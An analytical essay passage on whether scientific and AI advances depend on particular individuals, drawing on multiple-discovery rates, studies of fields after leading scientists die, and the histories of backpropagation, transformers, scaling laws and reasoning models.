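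At least one bias makes all the rates too low. People who hear that somebody has beaten them to an invention often drop the work, and unfinished work leaves few traces. The true figure for major inventions could therefore be above or below 38%, but it seems very unlikely to be near 2%, because so many of Potter's cases are well documented.

### What one person's absence changes

A rate of multiple discovery does not directly give the effect of losing one person. To get from one to the other requires a model, and Merton's ideas fit a simple one. Suppose that many people work on a problem independently, that each has a small chance of solving it before news of a solution gets round, and that on average m of them would do so. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery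 is

P(0) = e⁻ᵐ

If possible discoveries have an average of 2 discoverers each, people miss 13.5% of them. If someone who supplies 2% of the effort leaves, the average falls to 1.96 and people miss 14.1%. If the person who leaves supplies half the effort, the average falls to 1 and people miss 36.8%.

"Effort" here must include ability as well as hours. Merton thought a scientific genius was equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. So a long list of multiple discoveries does not show that every discoverer mattered equally little. One person could conceivably supply half the effort in a specialty of twelve people, but hardly in a field of ten thousand.

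Delay works in a similar way. If a field expects a success every 2 years and loses a tenth of its effort, it can expect one every 2.2 years, because

2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2

If the field loses half its effort, the wait for one success becomes 4 years. If ten successes have to come one after another, the field would take 20 years at full strength, about 22 without a tenth of its effort, and 40 without half. These figures assume that nobody replaces the missing person, so the longer delays would usually be shorter than shown here.

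The calculation can also run backwards, from the observed rates to the mean. Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share with only one discoverer is

m / (eᵐ − 1)

so a given share of multiples corresponds to a particular value of m:

| Share of discoveries with more than one discoverer | Mean number of discoverers | Possible discoveries that nobody makes in the period |
|---|---|---|
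| 2.5% (about Clancy's estimate for papers) | 0.05 | 95% |
| 38% (Potter's successes and near-successes) | 0.9 | 41% |
| 55% (all of Potter's parallel work) | 1.4 | 24% |
| 69% | 2 | 13.5% |

On this model, if 38% of major inventions have a second successful inventor, people miss about 41% of the major inventions they could have made in the same period. Researchers can't see the missed inventions, because Wikipedia's timeline includes only those that appeared. On this model, then, Potter's rate doesn't show that major inventions were bound to appear, although it is often taken to.

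The 41% is probably too high. If second inventors often gave up when they heard about the first, the real mean is above 0.9. An invention missed in one period may also be made later. But the direction of the bias is clear enough, and it affects every study that starts from a list of successes.

### Crowded problems and neglected ones

The Poisson model assumes that every problem attracts the same effort on average. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with citation data and concluded that it was wrong.

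They used the disruption index, a number that compares how often later papers cite a given paper with how often they cite the work it built on. Let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite the given paper and none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later authors cite the paper but not its predecessors. Li and colleagues interpret this as a new solution to a problem displacing an older one, as light bulbs displaced candles. They count two papers that displace the same earlier work as a multiple discovery. Alonzo Church's 1936 work and Alan Turing's 1937 work qualify because both reformulated results from Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper.

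To check the interpretation, Li and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 2% of more than 40 million journal articles. Of these papers, 62% were in the same field as their most-cited reference, against 1.5% expected by chance. They then took 12,564 high-scoring papers with at least 100 citations each and grouped those that had displaced the same work. Most groups were small, but a few were far larger than expected under a Poisson distribution, a pattern called a long tail. They also found long tails in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the protein databank. They reject Merton's mathematics but think their results support his main claim, that discoveries are inevitable.

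There are good reasons to doubt that the index identifies discoveries at all. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it measures a change in what people cite, which can happen for many reasons. A paper can score 0.33 on the basis of only three later papers. In the data they examined, the countries with the largest share of papers scoring above zero were Iraq and Nigeria, at 57.5% and 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems may just have different citing habits. They were criticising a different paper, on whether older scientists do less disruptive work, but it used the same index. Li and colleagues avoid the problem of tiny numbers by requiring at least 100 citations, but this doesn't correct for differences in citing habits.

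The index can also misjudge simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that if two papers announce the same breakthrough and one cites the other, that single citation can move the citing paper's score from 1 to −1 in the extreme case. They looked at the ten landmark papers whose scores on the index differed most from those on their own measure. Every one was either part of a simultaneous discovery or half of a breakthrough that its authors had split between two papers. So a researcher who keeps only papers with high scores may throw out some of the best examples of multiple discovery.

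Two papers that build on the same earlier work may still not be independent of each other. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently in 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick published theirs. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results, and it is unclear how soon they would have found the structure without her.

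The long tail itself is easier to believe, because three of the four data sets do not depend on the index. It does not support inevitability, however. Suppose that half of all problems are crowded, with a mean of 3.9 discoverers, and half are neglected, with a mean of 0.1. The overall mean is still 2, but the share of discoveries that people miss is

½ (e⁻³·⁹ + e⁻⁰·¹) ≈ 0.46

or 46%, compared with 13.5% when every problem gets equal attention. Extra people on a crowded problem add little, because somebody was going to solve it anyway, and the neglected problems go without. For a given average, the more unevenly people spread themselves, the more they miss.

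A long tail could also arise because discoverers influence one another. That would be no better for the inevitability claim, because a scientist who got the idea from the first discoverer is not a backup for that discoverer.

In the same example, individuals matter most on the neglected problems. If someone who supplies half the effort on a crowded problem leaves, the share of discoveries people make there falls from 98% to 86%. On the neglected problems, the same loss cuts the number of discoveries almost exactly in half.

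### How long the wait would be

From his rates, Clancy calculates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will have an idea and publish it, the chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks might be realistic for an important idea, it is 12%. He concludes that other people would probably have produced the main body of scientific and technical knowledge, but probably not most of the details.

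His calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which might well be wrong. The chance could rise as neighbouring discoveries make the missing one more obvious, or fall as researchers lose interest in the area. He also looked at how often people try to patent something already patented, and estimated that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented in a later decade. He does not put much weight on this figure, since it includes people who copied an invention and leaves out people who checked the patent records and so never applied.

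Political divisions provide a more natural test. After the First World War broke out, scientists on the two sides had trouble getting each other's journals, and the share of their citations that went to the other side fell by 85%. The titles of their papers also grew steadily less alike until the war ended, so the two communities were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel. The Cold War similarly divided mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he was able to ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

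These cases are good evidence that an able, well-funded community can miss a discovery within its reach for decades. They are weaker evidence about the most important discoveries. To test whether those are missed too, Clancy would like someone to check how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that stayed behind the Iron Curtain had a counterpart in the West.

In 2026, Potter tried another approach, asking Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, how early people could have built each of 166 inventions. About 90% of them appeared within 50 years of the model's estimate of when building them had become straightforward, and electronic inventions had the shortest waits. These estimates may be unreliable, because the model has read when each invention really appeared and may have placed the "straightforward" date nearby for that reason. The histories it learned from may be biased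 in the same way, since historians who know what was invented tend to mention the prerequisites that the inventor happened to use. The sample also includes only inventions that somebody made, so it leaves out any useful machine that people could easily have built in 1900 but still haven't thought of. Even if the result is right, a wait of up to 50 years leaves a lot of room for individuals to make a difference.

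Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but hardly anyone took notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at similar results. Ogburn and Thomas list this as a multiple. But three rediscoveries in one year, after none in the previous 35, suggest that the chance of discovery was not constant. Biology had presumably changed in the meantime, so that more people were asking how heredity worked and were ready to take notice of an answer.

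Merton thought that multiples help here too, because a finding is more likely to get attention when several people announce it. If Mendel had never done his pea experiments, biologists would probably still have discovered the laws of heredity in about 1900. But a reader who understood his paper in 1866 might have brought genetics forward by a generation.

Clancy thinks that the ideas most at risk are important ones that did not look important beforehand, because few people work on them. Potter's results are mildly reassuring. His list includes some discoveries whose importance people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. However, he calls this evidence weak because he did not separate these discoveries from inventions that everybody could see the need for, such as the miner's safety lamp. The value of human-level AI is obvious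 to the people trying to build it, so many people are likely to be working on steps that plainly lead towards it. But a method that looked like a dead end when somebody first proposed it may have had only one person working on it.

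## What happens to a field when a leading scientist is lost

Counts of multiple discovery depend on what historians happened to record about rivals. Economists have tried a more direct approach. They follow the people and fields left behind when an active scientist dies, and compare them with similar people and fields that had no such loss.

### Why a death works as an experiment

Economists call a leading scientist's death from a heart attack a natural experiment, because chance decides which fields lose a leader this way, however promising they are, much as a coin toss can decide which patients get a new drug. Retirements and changes of subject are misleading cases, because people often leave a field when it is running out of good problems, and it might well have declined even if they had stayed. An expulsion can serve the same purpose as a sudden death if those who order it don't care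 about the research. The Nazi government, for example, dismissed scientists for having Jewish ancestry whether or not their departments were flourishing.

A comparison group is still necessary, because fields rise and fall anyway. Suppose a small field published 10 papers a year before its leader died and 8 a year afterwards, while similar fields whose leaders lived went from 10 to 7 over the same years. The field's output fell, but it was still about 14% higher than expected (8/7). This method is called difference-in-differences. All the effects of deaths given below are measured this way, so a "rise" may only be a slower decline.

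The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that, but they can compare the groups in the years before the death. In the three studies of deaths described below, the groups had moved roughly in parallel until then.

### The people who worked with them

The death of a star scientist lastingly reduces the output of the star's co-authors. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed 5,267 co-authors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They matched nearly all of these co-authors to people with similar career lengths and publication records who had written with living stars. After the deaths, the co-authors' output, with more weight given to papers in frequently cited journals, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group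 and showed no sign of recovering. As a check, the researchers assigned random dates of death to the comparison group's stars and found no effect.

Part of the 8% is simply papers that the star was no longer there to help write. Without those, the fall is about 5%. Since each star had 47 co-authors on average, even this smaller figure adds up:

47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4

So the indirect loss was roughly the output of two or three average co-authors, on top of the star's own work.

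By the paper's estimates, the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, against about 6% for the others. Frequent or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest, and the typical pair had not published together for years, so the loss probably did not come mainly from teams missing the star's skills. Neither the amount of grant money the star had received nor whether the star sat on the panels that award it made a clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they call their case for this circumstantial.

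Even inventors who aren't stars can be hard for their collaborators to replace. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents each. Eight years after the death, their co-inventors were earning 4% less than the comparison group, or about $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%. Tax records don't give the cause of death, so the researchers repeated the analysis without people who had claimed large medical expenses, and the results held.

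In this study, unlike the one on star scientists, close collaborators lost the most. Co-inventors' patents fell by about 9% over the whole period after the death, but their patents that didn't involve the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. Jaravel and colleagues think that two people get better at inventing together over several projects, and that the survivor has to start again with a new partner.

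The harm did not spread much further. Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead person lost nothing and even patented slightly more, perhaps because they gained resources or a better chance of promotion. There was no detectable effect on people who had worked with one of the co-inventors but not with the dead person. An employer may therefore be able to replace a dead inventor even when the inventor's collaborators can't.

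### The rest of the field

The co-authors' losses would be a poor guide to the whole field if other people took over. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whether they did, using the deaths of 452 star life scientists between 1975 and 2003. For each paper on which a star had been the senior author in the last five years of life, a search algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine found the papers closest to it in subject. Each cluster counted as a subfield, averaging about 76 papers at the time of the death. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 for comparison.

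In the subfields that had lost a star, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less and everybody else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes together come to

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

which is close to the researchers' direct estimate of 5.2%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change at all. About half the stars had died after a long illness, which might have let them choose successors, but the main results were similar for sudden deaths.

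Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders waited until the star died because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, the influx was about 13% in subfields whose star was more highly cited than the median, and about 4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the rest. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately, since in the five years before they died only three of the 452 sat on grant panels and only three edited journals. The influx also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels,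 though such subfields may differ in other ways.

These counts leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that fields are better off without their stars. If a star had been writing more than about 5% of a subfield's papers, the subfield's total output fell even though everyone else's rose. The newcomers' overall output also did not increase, so they wrote more in the dead star's subfield by writing less in others.

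### The same output or the same discoveries

| Who died | Whose work the researchers measured | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 112 star life scientists | Their co-authors | −8% |
| 112 star life scientists | Their co-authors, leaving out papers with the star | −5% |
| 452 star life scientists | Their former collaborators, within the star's subfields | −21% |
| 452 star life scientists | Everybody else, within the star's subfields | +9% |
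| 4,714 inventors | Their co-inventors' citation-weighted patents, after eight years | −15% |
| 4,714 inventors | Colleagues who had never shared a patent with them | No loss |

These results fit together fairly well. When a leading scientist is lost, close collaborators lose a partner or a source of ideas and don't find an equally good one. People further away lose little, and some of them start working in the scientist's area. If replaceability meant only that others would keep publishing papers in the field, the average star would be highly replaceable.

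But replaceability also depends on whether others would have produced the same advance, and the evidence suggests they would not have. Most of the growth after a star's death came from papers that did not cite the star's work. The newcomers were not finishing the star's projects, some of which may have waited years for somebody else or never been done. None of the three studies traced what happened to these projects. Researchers could do so by checking when, if ever, other people completed the projects described in the last grant applications of scientists who died.

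An abandoned line of work would matter less for a singularity if, as Vinge thought, several routes lead to one.

### Losing much of a department

Nazi Germany dismissed many scientists at once, and Allied bombs destroyed buildings and equipment. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how these losses affected the output of scientific departments. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th.

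The bombed departments recovered, but the ones that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Waldinger also found that dismissals of star scientists reduced output much more than other dismissals.

He could separate the two kinds of loss because most of the dismissals came years before the bombs. This is not usually possible in a war. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. That drop can't be read as the effect of losing people, because 22% of the top universities had suffered physical damage, some of the most prolific scientists were publishing from abroad, and joint work with Russians had fallen by more than 40%.

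Another of Waldinger's studies, as Jaravel and colleagues summarize it, found that losing a co-author of average quality to the dismissals cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. It found no such drop among other colleagues at the same university. This suggests that departments fell behind mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and did not find equally good successors.

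But many of the dismissed scientists carried on working. The mathematician Emmy Noether moved from Göttingen to Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania, and her colleague Richard Courant built up a mathematics institute in New York. The United States gained some of what Göttingen lost, so the effect on mathematics as a whole was presumably smaller than the effect on Göttingen. An expulsion is therefore better evidence about where research gets done than about whether it gets done. The same caution applies when researchers leave one AI company for another.

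We also cannot estimate the effect of losing a hundred scientists by multiplying the effect of losing one. The outsiders who moved into a subfield after its leading scientist died came from other, intact subfields. If a whole specialty disappeared, newcomers would have many gaps to fill and few experienced people to learn from.

### The rarest contributors

"Star" in these studies is a fairly broad term. The pool from which Azoulay and colleagues drew their 452 cases contained 12,935 people, about one in twenty American academic life scientists. Somebody who makes a contribution that comes once in a generation would be a tiny part of such a sample, and an average could easily hide the effect of losing them. For example, if nine subfields in ten grew by 15% and the tenth shrank by half, the average would be

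0.9 × 15% − 0.1 × 50% = 8.5%

or almost exactly what the researchers found for non-collaborators.

The stars in this sample also died late, at a median age of 61. By then most of them had probably published their best ideas, and other people could use them. If Albert Einstein had died in 1935, a study like this would have measured how physicists managed without his later attempts at a unified field theory. Measuring how much the theory of relativity depended on him would require a world in which he died in 1904, before he published it. *Superstar Extinction* acknowledges that a full account would have to include the benefits a field received while the star was alive, but says it could not identify an experiment that would measure them.

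Papers and citations are also imperfect measures of progress. Ten competent papers can be worth less than one that solves the problem, and a paper may collect citations because its topic is fashionable. Azoulay and colleagues checked the newcomers' papers with the disruption index and found no sign that these papers overturned earlier work, though that index also has problems.

Finally, none of these studies is about AI researchers. Most academic life scientists work in small groups, and entering a neighbouring subfield usually doesn't require very large equipment. Training the largest AI models takes a lot of expensive computing, much of it owned by a few companies. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often where equipment is scarce and costly, and leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. They did find similar effects in subfields with many clinical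 trials, which also need large organizations, but only a tenth of their subfields were of this kind. If they are right about insiders, the death of a leading AI researcher might change the direction of the work less than a death in biomedicine does, because the successors would already have been working on the same projects.

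## Who made AI's main advances, and who else was close

The history of AI is short enough that we can check who else was close to making each main advance. Today's language models depend on five of these advances. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, and graphics chips made it fast enough for large networks. Most language models use the transformer design. Scaling laws gave companies a reason to build much bigger models, and reinforcement learning trained models to reason at length before answering.

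### Backpropagation

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. To improve the network, one needs to know how a slight increase in each weight would change the network's error. The obvious way is to increase the weights one at a time and rerun the network after each change. NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud in the 1980s, had 18,629 weights, so a single round of adjustments would have taken 18,630 runs.

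Backpropagation gets all the answers at once by working backwards from the error. If the error E depends on c, c depends on b, and b depends on a, then

dE/da = dE/dc × dc/db × db/da

The algorithm calculates dE/dc once and reuses it for everything earlier in the network. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many weights there are.

Many people found this method, and most of them had no interest in AI. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, lists inventors who were working on chemical plants, electronic circuits and compilers. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had the idea in 1970 while trying to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, a year after it had become famous among neural network researchers.

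Paul Werbos, a student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation for neural networks in about 1971, while trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into equations. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Marvin Minsky, one of the best-known AI researchers of the time, declined to support him. The method needs artificial neurons whose output varies smoothly, and Minsky said everybody knew that real neurons either fire or don't. Werbos did not publish a description of the method for neural networks until the early 1980s.

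The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing about Werbos. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him that it wouldn't work, and took it up only after spending more than a year on a rival method that disappointed him. When Hinton asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, everybody refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. Their 1986 paper with Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each published a version in 1985. Rumelhart later counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries, and Hinton also says that many people discovered it before him, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

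The invention of backpropagation depended very little on any one person, but its adoption depended much more on who backed it. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two layers, and Widrow said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like it. They never found it, although control engineers were using closely related mathematics at the time. Werbos had it but could not get anyone to listen. For about fifteen years, too few people with a following thought the idea was worth trying.

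Losing those fifteen years may not have slowed AI much. Minsky said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Even after 1986, a different technique did better at reading handwritten digits, and most machine-learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation again. If Werbos had found a patron in 1972, researchers would have understood neural networks sooner, but they might still have had to wait for faster computers before they could do much with the networks.

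### Deep networks on graphics chips

Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics chips, which draw the pictures in video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. A team at Stanford trained networks on graphics chips in 2009. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the IDSIA laboratory in Switzerland began doing the same soon afterwards, and in 2011 their networks won a contest in recognizing German traffic signs. Their final system had an error rate of 0.54%, against 1.16% for human testers.

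A year later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, in Toronto, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This result changed most researchers' minds. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet in about six days on two graphics cards sold for gaming.

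The Toronto paper cites the Swiss results, so the two efforts weren't strictly independent. But Cireşan's team came first, which shows that at least one other group could do this kind of work. In June 2012 a team at Google also greatly improved on earlier results for a larger version of ImageNet, using a network that ran on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Without AlexNet, somebody would probably have won the contest with a deep network within a year or two.

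The ImageNet photographs may have been harder to replace than AlexNet, the network trained on them. Fei-Fei Li's team spent years assembling ImageNet when most researchers were trying to improve their programs, not their data, and some of her colleagues had advised her against it. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled pictures, and a rival team would have needed them too.

### Attention and the transformer

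In the early 2010s, translation programs built from neural networks read a sentence one word at a time and squeezed it into a fixed set of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program look back at every word of the original and decide how much weight to give it. This is called attention. The program gives each word a score s for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

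wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Attention gives each word a score, converts the scores into weights, and mixes information from the words in those proportions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Teams at DeepMind and Facebook published related mechanisms within weeks, so attention looks like a multiple discovery.

These programs still handled words one after another, so they made poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once. In 2016 and 2017 several laboratories tried to fix this. In May 2017 Facebook published a translation system that combined attention with convolutions, which are filters that compare each word with its neighbours. A month later eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, which uses only attention to relate words to one another. It translated better after much less training. Nobody else had published the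 same design by then, and once it was public, others could use it without having to invent it themselves.

Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a route to the transformer from simple word counts, in small steps that each fix a problem with the one before. It is weak evidence that someone else would soon have invented the transformer, because Gwern presents the route as an imaginary history for teaching and says that the real transformer took a huge amount of trial and error. He describes the step from filters that adapt to nearby words to attention across the whole text as the trickiest, and not obvious. Two stages on the route, dynamic convolutions and a design called MLP-Mixer, date from 2019 and 2021, so nobody could have followed it in 2017, when the transformer was published.

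If the Google team had never worked on the problem, the transformer might plausibly have arrived one to three years later, though this is little more than a guess. Attention was already standard in translation, and researchers had a strong incentive to get rid of word-by-word reading. Another design might also have worked. Newer networks that read text in order, called state-space models, do nearly as well on many language tasks, but their designers could compare them with the transformer. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so the loss from not having it would probably have been small at first.

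### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how a model's error falls as its makers give it more data, more weights or more compute. In a simple form,

L = a / Cᵇ

where L is the error, C is compute, and researchers find a and b by experiment. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%.

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported laws of this kind in 2017 for translation, speech recognition and other tasks. In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that covered both the amount of data and the size of the model. Four months later Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, did the same for language models over a far wider range, and also included compute. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, had earlier worked at Baidu with some of Hestness's co-authors, so the two teams were not entirely separate.

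Anyone with enough computers can measure a regularity like this, so somebody was bound to find it once people were training models of many sizes. But the first team to measure it influenced what others built. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a 280-billion-weight DeepMind model trained with the same compute. Partly because of the first team's measurements, companies had spent two years building models that were too large for the text they trained on.

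### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To train such a model, researchers give it problems with answers they can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

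(r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 attempts in 16 are right, each of those scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi k1.5. Both companies claimed mathematics results close to those of OpenAI's o1. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months. The essay on keeping up with the GPTs repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

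DeepSeek had already published the scoring scheme above in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. But OpenAI had presumably had its method for some time before that release, and press reports of a reasoning project there go back to November 2023. Counting from when OpenAI discovered the method, its lead may have been more than a year.

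### Followers and independent discoverers

OpenAI's release of o1-preview showed its rivals that the approach worked, which is useful to know even without the details. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, of which one works, and each takes two months to test. Finding the one that works will take 11 months on average if the laboratory tests them in random order, but only two if it already knows which one to test. A rival that catches up two months after the leader's announcement might therefore have needed most of a year on its own, or might have given up after the third failure, so the two-month gap may understate how far the leader brought the advance forward.

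An independent discoverer shows that someone else was able to make the advance and would have tried, whereas a follower shows only that someone else was able to make it.

Epoch AI calls the boost that followers get a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had already come within three seconds of four minutes several times, so he might well have broken it that year anyway. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek. A clearer example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had made public only the outline of the design, but within seven months a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it, scoring about 80% on one measure against AlphaFold's 90%.

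| Advance | Team that made it famous | Nearest other team | Did the other team know of the famous result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Parker and LeCun, 1985 | No |
| Deep networks on graphics chips | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | No |
| Transformer | Eight researchers at Google, 2017 | Nobody with the same design | – |
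| Scaling laws | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | No |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, 2025 | Yes |

In three of the five cases, the team that got most of the credit wasn't first, which is good evidence that others could have taken its place. There is no such evidence for the transformer and reasoning models, which are among the most recent advances. This may be chance, but the work also takes far more computing power than it used to. Hinton programmed backpropagation in a weekend and Krizhevsky used two gaming cards, whereas Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch finds that the most notable recent innovations have come from companies with a lot of compute, such as Google and OpenAI, and thinks these companies probably have the best researchers too. If so, fewer teams can take the next step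 now than in 1986, even though far more people work on AI.

### Founders and advocates

Someone also had to fund the work. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were trying to start DeepMind, a company aiming at human-level AI, when few investors took the idea seriously. They spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized, and met the investor Peter Thiel, who supported it. His fund provided much of DeepMind's first money. Google bought the company in 2014.

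The sale alarmed Elon Musk, among others. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. Fisher and Severini describe how people who believe a technology is inevitable add to the effort to build it, and OpenAI's founding is a clear example.

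Altman later gave some of the credit to Yudkowsky, who by then had spent years warning that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind to find funding. Altman also called him "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is a good witness on the OpenAI decision, but he was not involved in starting DeepMind, and he may have been teasing an opponent.

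It is tempting to join these events into a chain. Without the Summit there would have been no DeepMind, without DeepMind no OpenAI, and without OpenAI no Anthropic, whose founders came from there. But suppose each of the three links has a 50% chance of being true. Then the chance that the whole chain holds is only

0.5³ ≈ 13%

and 50% may be generous for the first link. Hassabis was already a successful games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and might have found another rich backer in a year or two. The calculation leaves out influence by other routes, however, such as people who decided to work on AI after reading Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Nobody knows how many of them would have done so anyway.

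OpenAI's early bet on scaling brought a language model the size of GPT-3 forward by perhaps eight months. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in February 2019. A year later the largest published language model, from Microsoft, had 17 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. At the previous year's rate of growth, the largest model would have reached that size in about January 2021. The true gap could be larger, because the models that set the earlier rate were partly responses to GPT-2. It could also be smaller, because several companies were building bigger computers at the time and might have sped up anyway.

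Founders probably affected how AI developed more than whether it did. OpenAI began by promising to publish its research, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Rivals also became more secretive. With fewer or less hostile competitors, these companies might have kept publishing longer.

The founders' views probably also affected how much attention safety received. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all talked about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, some of them before starting their companies, and all three set up teams to work on it. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, publicly dismissed such fears. If people who thought like him had founded all the leading companies, safety research would probably have received less money, though governments and universities might have made up some of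 the difference.

### When leading people leave

Leading researchers have often left AI companies, and OpenAI's record suggests that progress can continue without them. In 2020 and 2021 Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues, including the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. In September 2024, two weeks after o1-preview came out, its chief technology officer and chief research officer resigned. OpenAI's best models have kept improving since. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives 129 to the version of GPT-4o from November 2024, 150 to GPT-5 from August 2025, and 158 to GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

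These departures are only weak evidence that the people were dispensable, because their methods stayed behind and they mostly went on doing similar work elsewhere. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was only two points behind GPT-5.5 on the same index. Unlike deaths, the departures from OpenAI therefore probably increased the number of teams that could take the next step.

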